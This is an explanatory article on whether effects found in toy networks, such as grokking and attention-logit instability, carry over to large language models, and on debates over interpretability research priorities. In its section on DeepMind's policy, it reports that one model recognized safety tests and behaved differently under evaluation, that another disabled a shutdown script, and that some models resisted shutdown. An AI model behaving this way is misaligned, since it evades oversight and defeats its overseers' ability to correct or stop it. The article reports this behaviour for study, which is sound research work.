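# Effects first found in toy neural networks, and the search for them in large models

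## Two routes of discovery, and the grokking experiment

Researchers first saw some of the best-known effects in deep learning in very small neural networks trained on artificial tasks, and only afterwards looked for them in large language models. The most familiar case is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but keeps failing on other examples until much later, when it gets those right too, often abruptly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the effect in *Grokking*, a paper from OpenAI. Their network was so small that anyone with a single graphics processor can quickly repeat the experiment. Other researchers then worked out how similar networks calculate. It is a separate question whether anything like this happens in a model with billions of parameters, trained on trillions of words. The answer bears on how much research effort should go into small artificial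 networks and how much into the large models that people use.

### Basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them in steps. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes the loss (a measure of how wrong the outputs are) and shifts every weight slightly to lower the loss. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

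Many training recipes add weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights, so that a weight stays large only if it keeps helping to lower the loss. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect in a small network trained on strings of thirty ones and zeros to detect whether the first three digits contained an odd number of ones. At first the network memorized its 1,200 training strings, with large weights spread over all thirty digits. Weight decay then shrank the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits, and the network began to get new strings right when the last of those weights disappeared.

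That network is a toy model, a small network trained on a simple, usually artificial task so that researchers can study it completely. Physicists have long worked this way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares the solvable cases of deep learning with the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, systems simple enough to work out on paper. The paper also points out that researchers can record every weight and intermediate value in a neural network. Networks are hard to understand because they are complex, and a toy model removes most of that complexity. A circuit is a set of network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, and in a toy model researchers can hope to find the whole circuit behind an answer.

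A large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network, trained on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it predicts the next token of a huge text collection, going through most of it about once. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Checkpoints are very important in the search for toy effects because a finished model doesn't show when it acquired an ability. Many developers publish only the final weights, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released all the intermediate checkpoints of their models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, along with the training data.

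### Large-first and toy-first discoveries

In a large-first discovery, researchers see an effect in a large model and then reproduce it in a small one to find its cause. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a clear example. Teams training large transformers had reported runs that became unstable with settings that had caused no trouble at smaller sizes. A transformer uses numbers called attention scores to compute how much each position in its input draws on every other. In one of the unstable runs, which trained an image model with 22 billion parameters, the instability came from these scores, which grew so large that each position ended up drawing on only one other.

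Wortsman and colleagues produced the same failure in far smaller transformers by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The remedy that had worked in the large model, rescaling the quantities that enter the scores, worked equally well in the small ones. This is good evidence that they had reproduced the same failure and not just a similar-looking one. They then used the trend in smaller models to predict that a larger one would become unstable at a particular learning rate, trained it, and confirmed the prediction. Their small networks were not strictly toy models, since they learned from ordinary web text, but the inference followed the order that defines this route. The instability had already spoiled large training runs, and the open question was its cause.

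In a toy-first discovery, someone finds an effect or a mechanism in a toy model before anyone has seen it in a large one. Researchers may fully know the cause, down to individual weights, without knowing whether the effect exists anywhere else. Failure is also harder to interpret than when researchers start from a large model. If a small network does not reproduce an instability known from a large one, researchers still know the instability is real and can try another small set-up. A large model may fail to show a toy effect because the effect depends on conditions that large-scale training lacks, because the researchers measured the wrong thing, or because the effect was only ever a property of the toy model.

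### The experiment of Power and colleagues

Researchers discovered grokking by accident, through the toy-first route. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI wanted to find out how many sums a language model had to see before it could add any two numbers. Their models memorized the sums but failed on new ones, until the pair accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) reports that the team's leader, Alethea Power, told a conference that a colleague had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop the training.

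Each published experiment used a table of results for an operation on two inputs. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers from 0 to 96, and counting past 96 leads back to 0, as on a clock face. A table with one row and one column per number can therefore hold every possible answer. Power and colleagues trained the network on a random subset of the cells and tested it on the rest, a task they compared to solving a Sudoku. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits or indication of order, so the network could learn what the symbol for 12 meant only from the equations that contained it. The team tried a dozen operations, including addition, division, several polynomials and the composition of permutations of five objects.

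Power and colleagues' best-known run is on division modulo 97. Without division by zero, the table has 9,312 cells, and half of them went into the training set. The network was a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. Its accuracy on the training half came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out half, called validation accuracy, barely rose above chance (about 1 in 97) before step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000, after roughly a thousand times as many steps. With the paper's usual batch of 512 equations, an epoch takes nine steps, so the network had gone through its training equations about a hundred times when it had memorized them, and about a hundred thousand times when it could fill in the rest of the table.

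The team deliberately made this an extreme case, switching off weight decay and extending the training to show how late the improvement can begin. Even in these first experiments, the extent of grokking depended on the settings. Most of their other experiments used weight decay, which on the permutation task more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most other adjustments. When the network had only 25 to 30% of the permutation table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, the two curves stayed closer together. The network never generalized on one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y, within the allotted steps, even with 95% of its table in the training set.

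The result still surprised people. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) write in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that large-scale work leads people to expect test curves to closely follow training curves. When the loss on held-out examples starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, engineers conclude that the network is overfitting, or memorizing its examples at the expense of the general pattern, and they stop the run. In the division run, the validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall, so an engineer following the normal rule would have stopped long before then. Researchers had already documented double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again, but practitioners considered it unusual and had not seen a delay on this scale. Hattie Zhou, a researcher outside the team, asked in MIT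 Technology Review, "Can we ever be confident that models have stopped learning?"

The network's internal representation of the numbers was also surprising. When the team projected it onto a plane, the numbers lay in a circle, although nobody had given the network the rule that the arithmetic wraps around. Neel Nanda and colleagues later reverse-engineered a simpler network and found that it added numbers by treating them as angles, a procedure now known as the Clock algorithm.

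The word "grokking" has since come to be used more loosely. Jeffares and van der Schaar observe that it has no strict definition, and that researchers consider an effect more like grokking when the gap is longer, the training accuracy is closer to perfect and the jump is more abrupt. Many claims about large models concern delayed generalization, which is weaker than the pattern in the division run. It means only that performance on unseen cases rises some time after the network has fitted the training cases, whether abruptly or not.

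### How pretraining differs from the toy setting

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their paper, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, lists the ways pretraining differs from the toy experiments. Comparing the division run with a documented pretraining run shows how much the two differ.

| | Division modulo 97 (Power and colleagues) | Olmo 3, smaller model (Ettinger and colleagues) |
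|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 400,000 | 7 billion |
| Training set | about 4,700 equations | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Passes over the training set | about 100,000 | one, with some of the best web text repeated up to seven times |
| Training steps | about 1 million | more than 1 million |
| Test | the other half of the same table | a suite of 43 benchmark tasks |

The numbers of steps are similar, but nearly every step of pretraining brings new text, which changes what the training loss measures. A network that has seen the same equation a hundred times can get it right from memory, so only the held-out cells show whether it has learned the operation. A language model on a single pass has not seen most passages before, so a low loss on the next batch already shows some success on unseen text, and the contrast between a training curve and a validation curve largely disappears. Li and colleagues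 note that the loss on some samples may settle before training reaches them, which repeated exposure cannot explain.

"About once" needs some qualification, because developers increasingly repeat high-quality text as it runs short. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured how much this repetition helps. In their main experiments, a second pass over the same text was worth 87 to 102% as much as the same amount of fresh text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes when the training budget was at most 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Developers who follow these results have little reason to go much beyond ten passes, whereas the division run made about 100,000.

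Pretraining data are also mixed. About 76% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 collection come from web pages, 14% from academic documents and 7% from code, with mathematics and encyclopedias making up most of the rest. A model may fit one kind of text early and another late. The overall loss averages over all of them, so a delay confined to mathematical text, for example, could go unnoticed.

The hardest part of looking for grokking in a language model is choosing the test. Power and colleagues could hold back half of one table and be sure that both halves followed the same rule. Pretraining has no equivalent, because the model learns to predict tokens and its developers then judge it on question answering, programming or mathematics, in formats that may hardly resemble the training text. Li and colleagues consider the usual comparison of training and test curves invalid here and adapt the definition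 of grokking. Researchers have to decide which training passages belong with which test questions, and when the model has "fitted" a passage. Those decisions can affect whether a delay appears at all, so the strength of a report of grokking in a language model depends on how well the passages and questions were matched.

### What counts as a counterpart

A counterpart is an effect in a large model that is said to correspond to an effect in a toy model. The word can mean three different things, and the later sections report which kind of counterpart researchers found for each effect.

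The weakest requirement for a counterpart in a large model is the same visible behaviour, which for grokking is a long gap between fitting the training cases and succeeding on others. A stricter requirement is the same internal mechanism, meaning that the large model does the task with a circuit like the toy network's. Behaviour is poor evidence of mechanism even among toy models. Quanta Magazine reports that a team at MIT trained many small networks on modular arithmetic and found that some used the Clock algorithm, others used a different geometrical procedure, and most used methods the team could not decipher. A large model might also do sums with a circuit like the toy network's but have acquired it without any delay, so it would share the mechanism without having grokked.

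The remaining sense is practical, and requires the effect to be large enough to matter to someone who trains or uses the model. Jeffares and van der Schaar emphasize this requirement and class grokking among the "edge cases", effects that challenge intuition but do not appear prominently in practical applications. The training instabilities that Wortsman and colleagues studied met this standard before the small-scale work began, because they were already a problem for people training large models. Someone who starts from a toy model has to show practical importance separately, because finding the same behaviour or even the same circuit in a large model does not establish it.

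## The view that research should start from what large models do

Some researchers think most work on neural networks should start with something a large model has already done, and then use small networks to explain it. Wortsman and colleagues worked this way.

Their main worry is self-deception. "It's really, really easy to fool yourself when doing research," said Neel Nanda in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025. Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had earlier done successful work on a toy model, reverse-engineering the modular-addition network that uses the Clock algorithm. Nanda also warned that "even if your insights are true, they're not necessarily useful."

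Research that starts from large models proceeds in a loop. Researchers observe an effect in a large model, then look for settings in which a small model shows the same effect, comparing the two models' internals as well as their loss curves. Runs take little compute in the small model, so they can vary one factor at a time to find which ones matter. The resulting explanation should let them predict what a model of another size will do, and they train that model to check. Finally, they try the remedy in a large run, and if it fails, they try to explain that failure next.

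### The loop applied to training instabilities

Wortsman and colleagues studied two failures this way. The first was the runaway growth of attention scores in the image model with 22 billion parameters. For each position i in its input, a transformer computes a list of numbers called a query, qᵢ, and for each position j it computes another list called a key, kⱼ. The attention score is zᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of each list. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights that add up to one. A score that is 10 higher than another therefore gets about 22,000 times the weight, and when scores reach the thousands, a single position gets practically all of it. The remedy, QK normalization, rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before the model multiplies them.

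The second failure came from PaLM, a large Google language model. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does not fix the scores' overall level. Late in unstable runs, the scores drift to very negative values. PaLM's training loss included a small penalty on (log Z)², where Z is the total that softmax divides by.

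To reproduce the failures, the team trained transformers of many sizes at seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3 and plotted the final loss against the learning rate. Both failures appeared in small models at high learning rates, the second in a network with only 2.4 million parameters. Without QK normalization, training broke down at lower learning rates as the models grew. This explains why settings that had worked in small models failed in large ones. With QK normalization, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3.

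The team then changed one thing at a time. The attention scores seemed to grow because the queries and keys became larger, rather than more closely aligned. Doubling the weights that produce both makes a score four times as large, and the team suspected that this compounding was the cause. The instability also occurred when they replaced softmax with a different function, so softmax did not cause it. The batch size and the number of training steps made little difference. With QK normalization in place, a longer warm-up (the opening phase, when the learning rate gradually rises) made models less sensitive to the learning rate. Adding layers increased this sensitivity faster than adding width did.

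They recorded the largest attention score in the first layer at step 2,000. Every run where this score exceeded 10,000 failed. By fitting a curve to the smaller models, they predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained the model and it failed, with a largest score close to the predicted one. They also tested directly whether large scores cause the failure, by forcing the scores in a network with 10 million parameters up to chosen values. Its performance began to worsen at around 1,000, and at 10,000 it did worse than a model that predicts each token from the previous token alone.

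The same method revealed a problem that was not yet well documented. AdamW, the algorithm that converts gradients into weight changes, divides by a quantity that includes a tiny constant, by default 0.00000001. Wortsman and colleagues noticed that gradients shrink as models and learning rates grow, and that the gradients were approaching the size of this constant. At that size, the weight changes become too small. Lowering the constant improved the loss of a model with 4.8 billion parameters. They found the problem from a trend across model sizes, before it had spoiled a large run, so research that starts from large models can anticipate failures as well as explain past ones.

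### Later tests of the explanation

QK normalization came from a large model, so it was tried at scale before the small experiments, and later work has continued that trial. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) calls it a simple and effective remedy and credits Wortsman and colleagues with showing that it allows higher learning rates. Other developers control attention scores differently. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the large language model Kimi K2 uses QK-clipping, which scales down the query and key weights when scores pass a limit. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another large model, describes using the same method to counter score growth under Muon, a newer optimizer. Small models trained at high learning rates are also still used to test such remedies. *Musec* (2026) compared optimizers on them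 and found that training was still unsteady with clipping alone.

Small runs can also be too reassuring. The usual form of QK normalization multiplies the rescaled queries and keys by learned factors, which can grow too. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), these factors grew slowly in a run with a 400-million-parameter model, then levelled off. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports a worse outcome in a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its developers added QK normalization after seeing excessive growth in longer runs and larger models. This helped, but the learned factors kept growing while the training loss hardly moved, and the developers eventually removed the factors. The two models differ in kind as well as size, so the comparison does not prove that scale made the difference, but it shows why the loop has to end with a large run.

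A more serious objection to the large-first route is that researchers can observe a real effect in large models and still give it the wrong small-scale explanation. The best evidence comes from Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. They first confirmed that excessive learning rates raise attention scores and make training fail. Then they chose a learning rate at which all 20 of their runs on clean text had succeeded, and inserted random tokens into the text. Training failed again, and attention scores were also large.

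The two failures looked alike but differed in their scores and weights. At step 1,000, settings with too high a learning rate became unsafe once the largest score passed about 4,000. Settings with noisy text became unsafe at about 1,800, and their scores never reached 4,000, even where all 20 runs failed. Their weights also stayed smaller. Yet QK normalization prevented every failure from noisy text, even at a noise level of 70%.

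An engineer therefore cannot tell the two causes apart by trying the remedy. Someone who relied on the 2023 explanation might normalize the queries and keys and leave the bad data in place, although Zhang and colleagues got the best models by cleaning the data. For the same reason, a remedy that works in both a large and a small model is weaker evidence of a shared cause than the confirmed prediction for the model with 4.8 billion parameters, which depended on the particular relation between learning rate, size and score.

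The deeper cause of the growth is also unsettled. *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability* (2025) attributes it to a bottleneck that arises when queries and keys are short relative to the length of the text. If so, longer texts should worsen the growth, and longer queries and keys should reduce it. Experiments confirmed both predictions, first on an artificial task and then in language-model training. This explanation may be compatible with the finding that queries and keys become larger, since it concerns why they do. Starting from a large model guarantees that there is something to explain, but researchers still have to test rival explanations against each other.

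### Google DeepMind's research policy

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, adopts a similar preference as policy for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's weights and internal values produce its behaviour. The team had given up its earlier aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. It now starts from a goal that would help advanced AI go well, which it calls a North Star, and looks for a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal.

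The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that showed no misaligned behaviour in its safety tests because it had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers at Anthropic computed the difference between the internal values produced by two contrasting prompts, then subtracted that difference from the model's internal values as it ran. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Nobody could have studied this behaviour in a network that only adds numbers, and until 2025 researchers had hardly seen it in any model.

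The example also supports the team's advice to try simple methods first. Interpretability researchers had put years of effort into sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values into many separate features, but these worked no better here than the single subtraction. The team itself had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it measured how accurately they reconstructed a model's internal values, but it learned little about whether they were useful. Proxy tasks were more informative, showing that the technique was good at finding unexpected features but simpler tools did better when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

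In another case the team did not need to examine Gemini 2.5 Pro's internals to investigate why it sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

In the post, the team advises researchers without a fixed task to begin in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks promising from several perspectives and often resembles important aspects of future systems. Examples include models that reason at length and worrying behaviour in deployed models. The team excludes toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and models built to show a particular trait. It considers all of these so artificial that a researcher may easily end up "studying weird quirks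 that will not generalise". The team accepts that there can be "great projects" in such settings, but it holds projects there to a higher standard and expects them to have a convincing North Star and proxy task.

Google DeepMind's "pragmatic" approach still allows research driven by curiosity. It lets researchers explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, after which they should look for an objective check on their findings. Correctly predicting the effect of an intervention is enough, provided the prediction concerns the model's behaviour and not just interpretability concepts. Researchers who find no such check should move on or extend the period, at most once. Team members disagree about how much undirected work the field needs, but agree that some researchers should do it. They think the field currently has too much of it because many researchers find it the most appealing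 kind of work.

The team holds this policy partly because it wants results within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that very capable AI arrives much sooner. It concedes that North Stars matter less to someone who only wants to understand neural networks, though it would still ask that person to validate ideas on objective tasks.

### Grokking and other toy problems as testbeds

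Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, applied similar reasoning to grokking in 2023. Pope at first welcomed grokking as a minimal example of how networks generalize, but later thought it was probably an unimportant artifact of training. It had attracted attention partly as an example of a sudden change during learning, and Pope pointed out that more realistic systems change suddenly too. One example is the formation of induction heads in language models, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Double descent was another candidate, and OpenFold was possibly a third. OpenFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and during training its outputs expand from a point to a line, then to a plane and finally to a three-dimensional structure.

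Pope also questioned how sudden grokking is. The best-known graph, which shows the division run, has a logarithmic horizontal axis. This squeezes the later steps together, so a "jump" that took up most of the training looks abrupt. Pope acknowledged that grokking can be much faster with weight decay.

Another objection was that experiments on modular arithmetic usually compare a general rule with pure memorization, which does not help at all on new cases. In realistic training there are more often several rules that all generalize to some extent, and researchers want to know which one a network will learn. Pope argued only that the evidence gave no reason to expect more from grokking than from studying ordinary image classifiers or language models. A few useful results from grokking would not refute this claim, which is about research priorities.

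Other critics have complained about toy problems in interpretability generally. They said researchers seldom explained why they had chosen a task, so readers could not know whether they had tried several and published the one that worked. The tasks also tended to have solutions that a person could guess in advance. For example, anyone who knows some trigonometry can think of doing modular addition by adding angles. Researchers have no such head start on the problems people use neural networks for, which are ones they cannot solve by writing a program. The critics argued that, as a result, the field had produced few tools that engineers would choose over existing ones. They accepted exploratory work on toy models but objected that it took up most of the effort.

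Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field but gives it similar advice: analyse problems "that really matter" instead of only toy problems that illustrate a method. Potts rejects the claim that interpretability has produced nothing useful, citing the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for another type of language model. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is harsher, concluding that none of the field's findings "have stood the test of time". But one of its main examples is a technique for visualising what single neurons in image classifiers respond to, which looked convincing mainly in hand-picked cases. Those classifiers were not toy models, so starting from a realistic system does not stop researchers from choosing favourable examples.

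### Objections to the policy

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected in a reply to Google DeepMind's post that researchers can hardly ever foresee how the most important discoveries will be used. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Potts lists fields that people once dismissed as irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption and information theory before digital communication.

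These examples are stronger evidence against demanding a foreseeable use than against starting from large models, because Newton and Darwin were explaining things that people had already observed, such as the motions of the planets and the variety of species. The examples also come from a list of successes, and judging the odds would require knowing how many obscure fields stayed obscure. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but defends the two-week limit as a point for deciding consciously whether to continue. Research on grokking would have passed the first such check easily, since the original surprise took only days, but it is less clear what proxy task would have justified the years of work that followed.

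In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives a different reason to aim for full understanding. He argues that future systems will probably differ from today's, and that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Gao also argues that ambitious research does get feedback, because researchers can test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the model still performs the task. He reports that circuits for simple behaviours now need about half a dozen small components, whereas a circuit published in 2022 contained over two dozen attention heads. A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail a large model has absorbed, and that a more modest goal would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. Gao's test measures progress in explaining the model under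 study, but a circuit in a toy network can pass it perfectly without having any counterpart in a large model.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that proxy tasks are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimize for it. The post's example is a lie detector that catches only models that openly state their intention to lie. It would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways that success on the task might not reflect progress toward the goal, but offers no general method for detecting when this happens.

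A 2026 critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, predicts a related kind of drift. Interpretability work can succeed by teaching people something about a model or by improving a chosen metric, and the critique expects researchers to favor the metric because progress on it is easier to see. It argues that methods that examine a model's internals take more work than simple prompting, so researchers will keep only those that outperform the simple methods, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding.

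This problem mostly doesn't arise with training instabilities. A run that diverges is itself the failure engineers want to prevent, so the measure and the goal are nearly the same. In safety research, the goal concerns future models that nobody can test yet. The instability example therefore supports the large-first loop more strongly than the use of proxy tasks.

The remaining difficulty is that researchers outside the frontier labs have less access to models and training data. Google DeepMind admits that it benefits from frontier models, their training data and large amounts of computing power, but believes that its approach also suits outsiders because simple methods need fewer resources. Two of its own examples give some reason to doubt this. It attributes the success of the Anthropic team behind the Sonnet 4.5 work partly to being among the first to examine new frontier models and to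 having private training records. The research group Palisade also found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the clarified instruction, but Google DeepMind could not investigate this properly because the models were closed.

Once somebody has reported an effect, reproducing it in small models makes it easier to study. Wortsman and colleagues presented their work as a way to study instability without large resources, although they still needed a 4.8-billion-parameter model to test their prediction. Small models are a weaker substitute for the first observation of an effect in a large model, especially when the effect unfolds during training, as grokking does. Outsiders can query a finished frontier model through its public interface, but for intermediate checkpoints they have to rely on open releases such as Olmo 3.

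## The view that small networks are the right place to start

Supporters of this view think researchers should first learn to explain networks small enough to explain completely. Most of them also want to understand large models, but they disagree with Google DeepMind's team about the order of work. Researchers can start with small networks without a frontier lab's models, training records or computing budget. Some of the arguments for starting small depend on results carrying over from one size to another, while others would hold even if no toy effect ever appeared in a large model.

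### The cost of an experiment

If developers increase a language model's training text in proportion to its size, the compute needed for training grows with the square of the model's size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate that training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million, or 65,536 models with 4 million. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

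Toy models can take even fewer resources to study. Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, runs *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series of monthly challenges in which anyone can try to work out the algorithms used by small trained networks. One network counts the distinct symbols in a string of ten. Each comes with its weights, training code and a starter notebook, so outsiders can check a proposed solution.

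Because small networks take little compute, researchers can also train many of them. A team that can train a large model only once cannot tell whether an effect depended on the random starting weights. The MIT team that found several different algorithms for modular arithmetic could do so only because it had trained many networks on the same task.

### Complete explanations and AlgZoo

It is easier to show that a claimed explanation of a whole toy network is wrong than to show that an explanation of one part of a large model is wrong. Researchers who explain only one part can always blame a failed prediction on the parts they haven't studied.

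The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, has turned this idea into a numerical test. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, treats an explanation of a trained network as an estimate of its performance, deduced from its weights. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. ARC's practical target is a deduced estimate at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. This is more demanding than Gao's test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, because a circuit can still work with everything else disabled even if no one knows why it gets 95% of cases right rather than 80%.

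AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and give the position of the second largest. Each network has a few hidden neurons and updates their values after reading each number, using the rule hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W hₜ + v xₜ), where hₜ is the list of hidden values, xₜ is the next number, W and v contain learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, another set of weights turns the hidden values into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer.

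| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | complete |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less complete |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

The smallest network shows what a complete explanation looks like. After working out how it operates, ARC built an ideal version by hand, which is easier to describe. After this version reads x₀ and x₁, its first neuron holds x₁ − x₀ if that is positive and zero otherwise, and its second neuron does the same for x₀ − x₁. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which always equals x₁ − x₀. This is positive exactly when x₀ is the smaller number, which in a list of two is the second largest.

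The trained network does nearly the same thing. The difference between its two scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive coefficients that take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions, the larger coefficient is on the side that guarantees the right answer. In the other two, perfect accuracy would require equal coefficients, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only on a sliver of inputs where x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. ARC calculated from the geometry that this sliver covers 1/(2π × 2,048) of the inputs, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Estimating the rate that precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of trials.

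ARC also has a stricter standard, which counts how many coincidences an explanation relies on. Each yes-or-no check of the weights that could have gone either way counts as one bit. For the smallest network, the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the comparisons in the four regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for about 22. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total, here about 40 bits, is no more than the amount of optimization that went into selecting the network, also measured in bits. It thinks this explanation plausibly meets this standard.

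Checking every region becomes impractical as lists get longer, because the number of regions grows exponentially. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. For the 432-parameter network, it had to look for meaningful features instead. It found one neuron that approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and others that help find the largest number with one position left out. A hand-built network that uses ten features of the second kind, one for each position, reaches 99% accuracy.

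This approach covered only five of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the others have denser connections, and treating approximate patterns as exact causes more serious errors in the more complex neurons. ARC could not turn its findings into an estimate that is competitive with sampling, and would consider doing so "a major research breakthrough". Readers who worked on the problem described more of the circuit, including a spiral that the hidden values follow over time. ARC asked whether they could derive such patterns from the weights rather than only observe them in runs. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Jacob Hilton of ARC still described models of this size as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

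Years of interpretability research have not produced a full account of a network with 432 parameters. ARC takes this as a reason to work on tiny networks until explaining a few hundred parameters becomes easy. But it could also mean that a full account of billions of parameters is out of reach, which is part of why Google DeepMind's team gave up that aim. ARC acknowledges this possibility, and says that its collection might only help researchers see how hard the problem is.

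### Tiny networks as a test of methods

Large language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so understanding such a model completely requires understanding how it does them. ARC concludes that explaining the tiny networks is practically a prerequisite for fully explaining the large ones. It thinks researchers in ambitious interpretability have put too much effort into partly explaining extremely complex models and too little into fully explaining slightly complex ones.

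The argument is convincing for methods meant to explain a network completely, but less so for more modest methods. Anthropic's researchers did not need a full explanation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find that a single subtraction from its internal values made it misbehave.

A method can also fail on a tiny network because it needs a large one. One example is in later work by ARC. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that beats sampling on multilayer perceptrons, which pass values through successive layers of neurons. The method starts from a statistical description of the random inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It tracks averages and covariances and, for greater accuracy, higher-order statistics that measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. For layers of n neurons, sampling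 takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reduce the mean squared error to about ε², while the best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε² if the target error is small enough. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the new method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

Those networks have about 330,000 weights, over 700 times as many as the one ARC cannot explain, but they are easier because their layers are wide and their weights are random. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the ratio of depth to width, which is 4 to 256 in this experiment. The unexplained network applies the same 16 neurons ten times, so its ratio is closer to 10 to 16, and training has given its weights structure that random weights lack. The new method is progress, but it does not meet the AlgZoo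 challenge.

Simon and colleagues want a theory of learning, a "mechanics", that makes accurate predictions about realistic networks, and they accept that it will break down in many small or handcrafted cases. If they are right, a method's failure on a tiny network is strong evidence against it only when the method doesn't depend on averaging over many neurons.

### Showing that a mechanism is possible

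Simon and colleagues consider solvable settings one of the main reasons to expect a theory of deep learning, because these settings reveal mechanisms that researchers can then look for in realistic networks. Their leading example is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input x by a series of weight matrices, W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x. The output is linear in x, but training is nonlinear because the matrices multiply each other.

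With suitable inputs and starting weights, the training of a linear network splits into separate equations, one for each independent pattern linking inputs to outputs. If a pattern has strength s and a two-layer network has learned an amount a of it, then a grows at a rate proportional to a(s − a). Growth is slow while a is close to zero, speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s. A pattern twice as strong is learned in roughly half the time, so the network learns the patterns in steps, strongest first. A smooth training rule can therefore produce long plateaus and sudden improvements. Researchers have observed a similar order in ordinary nonlinear networks, which often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

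Solvable settings can also create false expectations. The same paper gives the example of a network simplified so that its output depends linearly on its weights. Theorists can accurately predict how well this network will do on new examples, and the theory reproduces double descent. But the simplified network barely changes its internal features during training, and the theory often overestimates how much data real networks need. Simon and colleagues count modular arithmetic among the newer, fully nonlinear toy settings, and write that each captures only part of how networks learn.

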